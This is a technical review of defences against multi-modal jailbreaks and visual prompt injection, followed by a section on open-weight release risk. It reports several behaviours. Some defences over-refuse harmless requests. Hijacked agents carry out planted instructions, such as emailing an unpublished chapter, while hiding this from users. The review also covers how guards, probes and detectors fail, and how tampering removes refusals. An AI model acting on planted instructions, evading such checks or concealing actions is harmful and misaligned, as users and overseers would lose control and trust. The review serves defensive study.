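Most defences have only test results behind them, but randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. Jain and colleagues credit the method to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs a classifier on all of them and takes the most common label. No change to the image shorter than $R$ can alter that result, where

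$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise strength, $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and $p_B$ is the share that get the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

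With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the guaranteed radius is

$$R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.32$$

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 8/255, which most people would not notice, gives a change of length

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 12.2$$

This is 38 times the guaranteed radius. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, the guarantee covers only about a fifth of one brightness level per value.

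Stronger noise increases the radius, but reaching 12.2 with the same vote would take $\sigma \approx 9.5$, which would completely obscure the picture. More agreement among the copies helps only a little, since even if all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95. A change beyond the radius may still fail to fool the classifier, but its failure is no longer guaranteed.

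Free-form text makes certification harder because there is no short list of labels to vote on. A chatbot may word its answer differently for nearly every noisy copy, so no single answer gets a large share of the votes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by sorting the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and voting on the class. The guarantee then holds only if the sorting's error rate has a known limit. They also calculate that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies are enough with little loss, but a provider would still have to generate many answers to every request.

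The guarantee also covers only small changes to the image. It doesn't cover an attacker rewording the accompanying text, and adding even a short line of black writing to a white page changes the image by far more than 12.2.

### Turning pictures and speech into text

A text filter can check a drawn request once software has read it out of the picture. Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, go further and convert the whole picture into words. Their defence, also called DefenSee, has three steps:

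1. One program separates the regions of the image that most influence a vision model from those that it largely ignores. A second cuts out the main subject, and a third reads any writing.
2. GPT-4o describes the processed images in words.
3. The system puts these descriptions, the extracted writing and the user's own words into a template. The template instructs the protected model to look for harmful intent and to refuse if it finds any.

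The last step brings everything together, so it could also catch a request split between picture and text. To save time and avoid needless refusals, the system first compares each request with small sets of known harmful and harmless examples. It skips the three steps if the request closely resembles a harmless example and none of the harmful ones.

On the MM-SafetyBench benchmark, DefenSee cut the average attack success rate from 47.3% to 1.4% for the open model MiniGPT-4 and from 40.7% to 0.08% for a LLaVA model. It increased the average response time from 5.15 to 6.68 seconds. The protected models wrongly refused 12.2% and 13.8% of 218 harmless requests, a high rate for a general-purpose chatbot.

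The low success rates need some qualification because about a quarter of the benchmark's requests ask for legal, financial or health advice. A defence scores well by refusing these requests, even though many products exist to answer them. Removing the program that reads writing in images made little difference. Measured by a search for refusal phrases, the success rate on images containing drawn words rose from 1.79% to 1.90%, a difference of about two requests in 1,680. GPT-4o can read text in images, so its descriptions probably included most of the writing anyway.

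The team left perturbed images and multi-turn conversations to future work and did not test an attack tailored to the defence. An attacker who knew the example sets could try to make a harmful request look like the harmless examples, so that the system skipped its checks. An operator should also consider whether it is allowed to send its users' pictures to another company for description.

For speech, transcription does the same job. It should expose attacks that rely on wording, such as the spoken requests that Feng and colleagues placed inside stories. If the chatbot receives only the transcript, an unusual accent or tone can't influence it directly but may cause transcription errors. If the chatbot receives the audio and only the filter receives the transcript, the two may interpret an unclear recording differently.

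### Guard models for pictures and sound

A multi-modal guard model checks the picture and the typed words together, without first converting the picture to text. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of 100 typed harmful requests, but none when the same requests were drawn in an image. GuardReasoner-VL, a multi-modal guard, blocked 99 in both cases.

The same tests showed that a system's refusal rate can overstate how well its guard works. The system refused 91 of 100 drawn requests with a text-only guard and all 100 with the multi-modal guard. But the text-only guard blocked none of the requests, and all 91 refusals came from the chatbot. If an attacker had found a way past the chatbot's own refusals, nothing else would have stopped the request. A provider should therefore record which layer blocked each request in a test.

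These guards can be fast. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that a small guard from NVIDIA takes 76 milliseconds to handle a request with an image, compared with 118 for Llama Guard 4. Some guards write out their reasoning before they decide, which takes longer. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such guards on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, and used rewards to keep the reasoning short. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) instead proposes a faster guard for moderating conversations as they happen.

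False alarms depend heavily on what users send. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of its guard blocked between 0.11% and 0.60% of harmless requests in real multi-modal traffic, but between 3.69% and 5.05% in text traffic. The best version also blocked 6.12% of requests in two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. NVIDIA's guard made most of its false alarms on images of documents, so a company that processes invoices or forms should test it on its own files first.

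Some guards react to the style of a request more than its meaning. *Omni-UBench* (2026) replaced the harmful content of requests with meaningless material, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model acting as a guard, still flagged 87% of them on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of harmless requests whose wording resembled that of multi-modal jailbreaks. Such a guard can do very well on a list of known attacks while blocking many honest users. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports that attackers can also deliberately cause multi-modal guards to flag safe inputs.

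An operator that wants a different guard has many options. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares its own guard with eight other families of multi-modal guards. Because false alarms vary so much, the operator should test the candidates on a sample of its own harmless traffic as well as on attacks.

### Encoders trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training can make an image encoder less sensitive to small changes. In each round, the training software finds the perturbation that does the most damage within a set limit, then adjusts the weights so that the damage is smaller:

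$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is the correct output and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one value.

Malik and colleagues attached different encoders to the same language model and attacked each system with full access to its weights. One of the best encoders was adversarially trained on a huge set of captioned web images. The table compares it with an ordinary encoder and one that was adversarially fine-tuned more briefly. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels.

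| Encoder | Caption score, normal images | Caption score, under attack | Questions answered correctly, normal images | Questions answered correctly, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained at large scale | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

The large-scale encoder is much more robust, but the model using it still answers only half as many questions correctly under attack as on normal images. The fine-tuned encoder takes less compute to adopt because existing models can use it without retraining. But it lowered accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 42.9% to 31.0%, compared with 39.0% with the large-scale encoder.

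Also applying adversarial training to the rest of the model raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 51.9% to 49.4%. This worked only with a robust encoder. When Malik and colleagues tried the same training on a model with an ordinary encoder, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on normal images and to zero under attack.

A more robust encoder of the same size doesn't slow the model down after training. The hardened models also produced much less toxic text when given perturbed images with harmful prompts, although their training didn't cover jailbreaks. But a robust encoder still passes on a request written clearly in the image.

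### Safety training with pictures and sound

Developers can train the model itself to refuse harmful requests made through images or speech by including such requests in its refusal training. Zong and colleagues used this method to restore refusals that visual training had weakened. The training should also include harmless questions about the same images, or the model may learn to refuse whenever it recognises a certain kind of image.

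Newer open models seem to resist jailbreaks that use images better than older ones. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) paired openly harmful typed requests with related pictures and keywords drawn as images. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 84.9% of one set of requests. Three successive Qwen models of similar size, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, did so for 14.9%, 11.1% and 2.4%. Better safety training is a likely reason, but the models differ in many other ways.

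The 2.4% also comes from fixed requests of a well-known type. MMJailBench used a wider range of wordings and pictures and got harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-8B 19.8% of the time. Safety training may therefore have covered familiar forms of attack better than new ones.

A cautious system message is an easy substitute for more training, but it can cause many needless refusals, as it did in the speech tests by Feng and colleagues. AdaShield, a similar defence for images, cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on a test of school science questions from 64.0% to 39.5% in experiments by Wei and colleagues.

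### Removing the shift caused by a picture

Wei and colleagues also studied why a picture can make a model answer a typed request that it would otherwise refuse. Their evidence suggests that, at least for openly harmful requests, the model still detects the harm but does not go on to refuse. The activations for harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed three separate groups, and many of the harmful answers included safety warnings.

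Their defence, JRS-Rem, tries to undo the part of the picture's effect that prevents the refusal. The developer first collects 50 jailbreaks that worked and 50 requests that the model refused. At each layer, the software averages the activations of each group and finds the direction from one average to the other:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jailbreak}} - \mu_{\text{refusal}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jailbreak}} - \mu_{\text{refusal}}\|}$$

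When a request arrives, the software runs the model's first step twice, with and without the picture. The difference between the two sets of activations, $\Delta h$, is the picture's total effect. The part of that effect which points towards jailbreaks is

$$s = \Delta h \cdot d$$

If $s / \|\Delta h\|$ is greater than 0.2, the software subtracts $s\,d$ from the activations $h$ before the model begins its answer. This ratio is usually below 0.1 for harmless requests and above 0.3 for jailbreaks.

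Suppose a picture shifts the activations by a length of 10, with a component of length 3 in the jailbreak direction. The ratio of these lengths is 0.3, so the software removes that component. The remaining shift has a length of $\sqrt{10^2 - 3^2} \approx 9.5$, so most of the information from the picture remains.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem cut the attack success rate on the main set of requests from 84.9% to 12.4%. Subtracting an equally large amount in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%, so the defence's effect depends on the direction chosen. JRS-Rem also worked on perturbed images, where it cut the rate from 76.1% to 11.3%. It was less effective when only the picture revealed the harmful purpose, cutting the rate from 67.0% to 35.3%.

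JRS-Rem hardly changed the model's scores on three tests of general ability, and it adds two passes over the prompt, which take little time compared with writing a long answer. The tests use ordinary questions, though, so they don't show how often JRS-Rem makes the model refuse requests that sound dangerous but aren't.

Wei and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence. It succeeded on at most 14 of 100 requests, compared with 12 for an attack that ignored the defence. This is encouraging, but the adaptive attack may have been weak. At one setting it succeeded on only 6 requests, even though an attacker who knows about the defence could still use the simpler attack and succeed on 12. All these attempts used one model and one method of altering the image. JRS-Rem doesn't address text-only jailbreaks, and it requires access to the model's activations.

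### Following a request through the layers

Other defences use activations to detect and block attacks. Many look for a fixed pattern in one layer or a few. MTK, the method introduced in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead follows the request through every layer.

The detector needs harmless and harmful reference requests, but no examples of jailbreaks. For image models, the team used 300 harmless and 300 harmful requests. At every layer, the detector ranks the references by how close their activations are to those of the new request and records the rank of the nearest harmless one. For example, if the two closest references are harmful and the third is harmless, the rank is 3. In practice, the detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless references to reduce the effect of outliers.

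A model with $L$ layers therefore gives a list of $L$ numbers,

$$r = (r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_L)$$

For a harmless request, the numbers tend to stay low across the layers. A jailbreak often starts close to harmful requests and moves towards harmless ones in later layers, as its disguise takes effect. A simple program trained only on the lists of numbers from harmless requests then flags any list that looks unusual.

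Zhang and colleagues report the chance that the MTK detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. Guessing would give 0.5. Across three sets of image jailbreaks, MTK averaged 0.940 on a LLaVA model and 0.924 on Qwen-VL. HiddenDetect, an older detector, averaged 0.928 and 0.878, but it beat MTK on one of the three sets for LLaVA.

The new method has a clearer advantage in false alarms. It wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless but dangerous-sounding image requests for LLaVA and 7.3% for Qwen-VL, while six other detectors flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%. The worst of them, JailGuard, also takes a lot of computation because it makes 19 altered versions of each request and compares the model's answers.

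Zhang and colleagues tried adaptive attacks only on text models. They tailored an attack to each of four older detectors and counted an attempt as successful only if it produced a harmful answer and escaped detection. On average, 60% of attempts succeeded against Llama 2 and 88% against Vicuna. HiddenDetect caught 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none of those on Vicuna. Attacks against MTK succeeded 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna.

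MTK may resist attack partly because positions in a sorted list have no usable gradient. The attackers had to optimise a substitute, such as the distance to harmless references, and a better substitute might strengthen the attack. Images also let attackers search in much finer steps than text does, so the result for text may not apply to images.

### Checking the answer

A chatbot may accept text, images and audio, but it usually replies in text. A filter trained on harmful text can therefore check answers to typed, drawn and spoken requests without being trained on images or audio. If the detective-novel chatbot names the murderer, the filter checks that answer the same way however the reader asked. The attacker also has less control over the answer than over the upload, because the model writes the answer.

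This protection fails when the answer means little without the question. The reader could upload a numbered list of the characters and ask for the murderer's number. The reply "4" gives away the ending, but a filter that receives only the reply cannot detect that. Also giving the filter the picture and the question would help, but it would then need to process images and be exposed to perturbed ones. An answer in code or an unusual language can also get past a filter trained on plain text.

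Filtering an answer only once it is complete makes the user wait, but showing the text as the model writes it may let the user read something harmful before the filter blocks it. PGuard checks answers as the model produces them, and its versions wrongly blocked between 0.07% and 0.18% of harmless answers in multi-modal traffic.

When a product replies with pictures or speech, its output check has to cover them, as OpenAI's monitor does for pictures from its image generator. A text filter can check the words of a voice assistant's reply from a transcript, but not the tone or whose voice the reply imitates.

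ECSO, another defence, has the chatbot check its own answer. If the chatbot judges the answer harmful, the system replaces the picture with a written description and generates a new answer. In the DefenSee team's tests, ECSO took more than 15 seconds per request, compared with about 5 without a defence.

### Effects and costs compared

The table collects the main results. Success rates are the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

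| Defence | Tested against | Effect | Extra time | Wrongly refused or flagged | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on images | Perturbed images | Scores rose from near zero to about those of hardened models | Very little | Not measured | Held against attackers who allowed for noise, failed against full knowledge |
| DefenSee | Drawn words and generated pictures | Success fell from 47.3% to 1.4% on MiniGPT-4 | 1.5 seconds | 12.2–13.8% | Not tried |
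| Multi-modal guard models | Drawn requests | GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of 100 | 76–118 milliseconds for two other guards | 0.11–0.60% of real traffic for PGuard | Not part of these tests |
| Large-scale adversarial training of the encoder | Perturbed images | Correct answers under attack rose from 0% to 25.9% | None after training | Not measured | Yes, with full access to the weights |
| Safety training on mixed inputs | Typed requests with related pictures | 2.4% success against Qwen3-VL, though training may not be the only cause | None after training | Not measured in this test | Not tried |
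| JRS-Rem | Related pictures, drawn words and perturbed images | Success fell from 84.9% to 12.4% on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Two passes over the prompt | Not measured | At most 14% success on 100 requests |
| MTK | Three sets of image jailbreaks | Ranked attacks above harmless requests 92–94% of the time | Small | 1.4–7.3% of harmless requests that sound dangerous | Text models only |
| ECSO | Drawn words and generated pictures | Success fell from 43.0% to 33.3% on a LLaVA model | About 10 seconds or more | 3.2–3.9% | Not tried |

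The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the teams used different models, requests and graders. For example, in the DefenSee experiments, ECSO reduced the share of harmful requests that a LLaVA model answered from 43.0% to 33.3%. When Wei and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with another version of the same benchmark, the share fell from 81.4% to 23.1%. A provider can't predict a defence's effect on its own model from a published figure and has to measure it.

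Wrongly refused requests also add up when a provider uses several defences. At PGuard's highest rates of wrongful refusal, checking both requests and answers would block up to 0.78% of harmless multi-modal exchanges, or 7,800 in a million. A defence that wrongly refused 12% of them would block 120,000 in a million.

A provider can limit this by running a fast guard on all traffic and a slower check only on what the guard flags. If the guard flagged 0.6% of harmless requests and the slower check wrongly refused 12% of those, the system would wrongly refuse about 720 in a million harmless requests. The real number would probably be higher, because a harmless request that the guard wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly refused by the slower check. A harmful request that the guard misses never reaches the slower check, so the provider should set the guard to flag more than it would if a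 flag alone meant refusal.

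## Protecting agents that read screens and documents

In visual prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in a picture or on a screen that an honest user's agent reads. It is one form of indirect prompt injection, which also includes instructions hidden in ordinary text, such as emails and web pages.

For example, an editor at a publisher of detective novels might ask an agent to summarise a scanned manuscript from an unknown writer. One page contains a line telling the agent to email the unpublished final chapter of the next novel to an outside address. If the attack works, the agent sends the chapter and gives the editor a normal-looking summary.

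### Why refusals and filters miss planted instructions

Refusal training is little help here, because emailing a chapter isn't a forbidden request and the editor might ask for the same thing. A guard model that looks for harmful content has nothing to flag. Account monitoring would lead staff to the editor, since the attacker may not have an account. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim either, because, as Anthropic explains, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them.

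The model receives its standing instructions, the editor's request and the manuscript as one sequence of vectors. Markers show where each part begins, and the model learns in training to give more weight to the developer and the user. But this is only a tendency, and nothing in the calculation prevents words in the manuscript from influencing what the agent does next. Database programmers can prevent a similar flaw in web forms by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it uses the same calculation to understand a sentence and to act on it. Jain and colleagues trace the weakness to the ability to follow instructions that makes these models useful.

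Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in a document. If the editor asks the agent to fill in a form, the agent has to follow the form's directions. The model therefore has to infer from context whether the editor would want a particular instruction followed.

Attackers can also put instructions in pictures. A filter that reads only the text in a page's code won't find words inside a photograph, an advert or a scan, but an agent that works from screenshots receives them through its image encoder.

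People can also miss text that the model reads. In 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that an image could look harmless to the person who uploaded it but contain readable instructions once it was shrunk for the model. The browser maker Brave reported the same year that Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, could follow barely visible text in screenshots. A screening tool should therefore check the exact image that goes to the model, after any resizing.

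### Disclosures in 2026

Since 1995, browsers have applied the same-origin policy to stop websites from reading each other's data. An AI agent can get around this policy because it can open several sites on the user's behalf and carry information between them. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

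In June, the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). All six tools that LayerX tested leaked sensitive data. Most vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). The following month, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days, in *AI agent security*. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

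The researchers who ran these demonstrations needed only one attack that worked, so the results show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often an attack would succeed.

### Success rates in tests

*VPI-Bench* (2025) measured visual prompt injection with 306 test cases on five platforms. The attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that controlled a computer and up to 100% against those that controlled a browser. Existing defences helped only a little. Developers have since replaced the models behind those agents, and the newer models do much better.

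A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan tested more recent models against attacks written by people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability and resistance were only weakly related, so an operator can't assume that a more capable model is safer.

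Participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their instruction, and they knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, though they can often subscribe to the same product and practise on it. Only 8 of the 41 scenarios used screenshots, so the overall rates mostly reflect attacks through text.

Gray Swan later built a benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through its screen. Attacks succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

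Such scores depend on which attacks the benchmark contains. When Claude Opus 5 launched, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The same model scored 4.8% on the September version of the benchmark, which had 670 more attacks, although the test set-up had also changed.

OpenAI also reports improvement in its own tests, where 3.77% of indirect injection attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) explains that such percentages describe results in a set of test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

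### What happens over many attempts

A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

Real attack attempts aren't independent, because they share the same model, task and safeguards. In an extreme case, an agent might fail every time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. The average attack success rate would still be 1%, but 100 attempts at every scenario would succeed in only 1% of them.

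The table shows how far Anthropic's results depart from independence. In these tests, the company had switched off its safeguards against prompt injection.

| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | Scenarios actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 23% | 9% (10 of 110) |
| Fable 5, browser | 10 | 6.04% | 46% | 16% (18 of 110) |
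| Fable 5.1, computer screen | 200 | 0.07% | 13% | 14% (2 of 14) |
| Fable 5, computer screen | 200 | 2.50% | 99% | 43% (6 of 14) |

Successful attacks are concentrated in a few scenarios. All 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the browser came from 10 scenarios, in which 29% of attempts succeeded. Its result for the computer screen matches the formula only because just two attacks succeeded, each in a different scenario.

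Repeated attempts can also become more effective as the attacker learns. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used in its coding tests. A version with longer and more varied training raised the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 9% to 57%. This is a harsh test because a real attacker rarely gets to practise on the exact target, and repeated attempts give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

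An operator comparing products should therefore ask how many scenarios the attacker succeeded in and how many attempts were allowed, though this information isn't always available. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the published safety documents of four companies and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with repeated attempts. Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

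### Training the model and screening what it reads

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes injections, to teach them to resist injections while still completing legitimate tasks. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, so it can find weaknesses that people miss. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red in the tests that gave Astra's 0.21% rate, and an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

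This kind of training doesn't slow the agent down, and it can work on any type of input it covers, but it still relies on the model to recognise which instructions not to follow. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Screening separately checks new material before the model acts on it. Anthropic does this with what it calls probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the probes.

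The probes helped less when agents worked from a computer screen. They lowered the attack success rate against Fable 5 from 2.50% to 1.93% and left the rate against Fable 5.1 at 0.07%, which represents only two successful attacks, too few to measure an improvement. Better screening can make a large difference in a browser. In Anthropic's earlier test of Claude for Chrome, the original safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards reduced it to 1.4%.

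An image guard model can screen screenshots, but it has to check for instructions aimed at the agent as well as harmful content. Software that only extracts text will miss perturbed images, which can influence open computer-use agents. However, *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that success fell from 84.5% at the first stage to 20.3% for a completed attack.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1's biology and cybersecurity classifiers hand some requests to older Claude models, which are easier to hijack. About 16% of the browser attempts involved a hand-over, but these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time after a hand-over and less than 1% of the time without one. The two groups may have contained different tasks, but an operator should test every model that could handle a request.

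### Asking the user before risky actions

An agent can pause for approval before it sends data, spends money or deletes something. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI check called Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. The user sees what the agent would send and has to confirm it, or the system blocks the action.

The confirmation needs to show what the agent is really about to do, using details taken from the software that will carry out the action. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent may invent a plausible explanation for what it did, and that its activity logs are usually too long and complex for people to check. In the publisher's case, "Send report to colleague?" would be useless if the agent wrote the question. A message showing the outside address and the attached final chapter would give the editor a fair chance of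 stopping the attack.

If an agent asks for confirmation before each of 200 actions a day, and each answer takes five seconds, the user spends almost 17 minutes a day answering. Most people would probably start approving requests without reading them. Asking only about payments, deletions and messages to new recipients might reduce this to a handful of questions a day, but the agent could then take every other action without asking.

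Anthropic's auto mode replaces many such decisions with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, and combines it with the probes. In the browser tests, auto mode reduced the attack success rate from 2.64% to zero for Fable 5.1 and from 6.04% to 0.09% for Fable 5. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic reused attacks it had generated against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the attacker wasn't adapting to auto mode. The test also didn't measure how often auto mode blocks actions the user wanted.

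### Limiting what the agent can reach

Training and screening can fail because they depend on recognising an attack. Limits on the agent's access don't have this weakness. The chance that a planted instruction causes harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{agent follows it}) \times P(\text{action goes through} \mid \text{agent follows it})$$

Better recognition of planted instructions makes an agent less likely to follow them, while ordinary access controls can make particular harmful actions impossible even if it does. If the editor's agent can open only the folder of submitted manuscripts and has no way to send email, it can't leak the final chapter, whatever instructions it follows. Rewording the instructions doesn't help the attacker, because the access controls don't depend on the manuscript's text.

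This works only if software outside the model enforces the limit. A standing instruction never to email outsiders is just more text that the model may fail to follow.

Results for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this account. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Limits on the agent's actions may not explain the whole gap between the two settings, because they also differ in other ways.

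An operator can restrict an agent in several ways:

- It can run the agent in a separate browser that isn't signed in to the user's accounts, so that a malicious page can't use the agent to read the user's email or bank records.
- It can give the agent read-only access, or let it contact only approved addresses.
- It can divide the work, so that one agent reads outside documents without access to private data and another handles private data without reading the documents.
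- It can track where information came from and block an action if outside material may have influenced it and private data would leave the system. Microsoft's FIDES takes this approach, known as information-flow control.

Each restriction makes the agent less useful. An agent that isn't signed in anywhere can compare flights but can't use the customer's saved details to book one, and an agent without email leaves the editor to send every reply. Information-flow control can also block harmless work, because once the agent has read an outside page, the system may require approval for later messages even if the page contained nothing malicious. Dividing the work between agents fails if the reading agent can pass on a planted instruction in its summary, so the software has to restrict what the agents send each other, for instance to a title, a word count and a genre.

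Many companies already accept less useful agents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* cites a survey in which 98% of business leaders were unwilling to let AI agents take actions in core systems.

Access limits can't prevent harm through actions that the task requires. In one of the competition's scenarios, an agent sorting email marks a message about an important contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. An agent needs to be able to do both to sort email. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions related to the agent's task, so removing tools the task didn't need would have left many of these attacks possible.

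In such cases, an operator can keep the original messages, make changes easy to undo and have a person check important decisions against the source. The manuscript could also contain a line telling the agent to praise it. Access controls would not stop that, because the agent's job is to assess the book. The editor should therefore read some of it before making an offer.

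## Deciding whether to release weights, and what can be done afterwards

An operator can limit what its own agent does, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't control other people's copies or take them back. Tse and colleagues, in a framework that the Chinese AI company Z.ai helped to write, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't undo a release. The decision therefore depends on tests done before release.

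### Judging the model without its safeguards

NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well these resist prompts. A developer should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it could do if it never refused. For the detective-novel chatbot, the developer would check whether the model could name the murderer.

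Let $H(m)$ be a model's score on a test of some dangerous ability. Let $T$ be the set of tampered versions that an attacker could make from the new model with a given budget, and $A$ the set of models that people can already get, including tampered ones. The release then adds

$$\Delta = \max_{m \in T} H(m) - \max_{m \in A} H(m)$$

to what attackers can do. Policy papers call the resulting increase in danger marginal risk. A gap in test scores doesn't measure it directly, because the harm also depends on how many people want to use the ability and have the means to.

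The developer first has to specify the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes fixing six attributes before any test: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test that assumes one person with a few hundred dollars is weak evidence of what a state agency could do.

Next, the developer should make the tampered version by removing the model's refusals and training it to get better at the dangerous task, as a capable attacker would. If the developer filtered the training data, the test should also include an attempt to teach the model the missing knowledge.

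Comparing a tampered new model with untampered existing ones exaggerates what the release adds. Judging each release only by its increase over existing models also allows danger to build up. If ten releases in a row each exceeded the best available model by 10%, the last would score $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as high as the model they started from, although no single increase looked large. A developer therefore also needs a fixed upper limit. Tse and colleagues recommend setting it lower for open-weight models, because they lack the access controls that reduce some of the risk from hosted models.

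| Choice | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The tampered version adds little to what people can already get | The developer can't correct a mistake in its tests |
| Delayed release | Defenders can use the time to fix flaws, or testers need it to finish | The protection ends on the release date |
| Partial release, such as a smaller model or weights for vetted organisations only | The danger comes mainly from the largest model, or few people need it | Partners can leak the weights |
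| Hosted access only | The tampered version exceeds the fixed limit | Outsiders can't study or adapt the model, and a rival may publish a similar one |

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes such a test, which OpenAI did before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing, and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on exercises from hacking competitions.

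The tampered model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. But according to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and other open-weight models of the time, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but wouldn't advance them substantially, and OpenAI published the weights.

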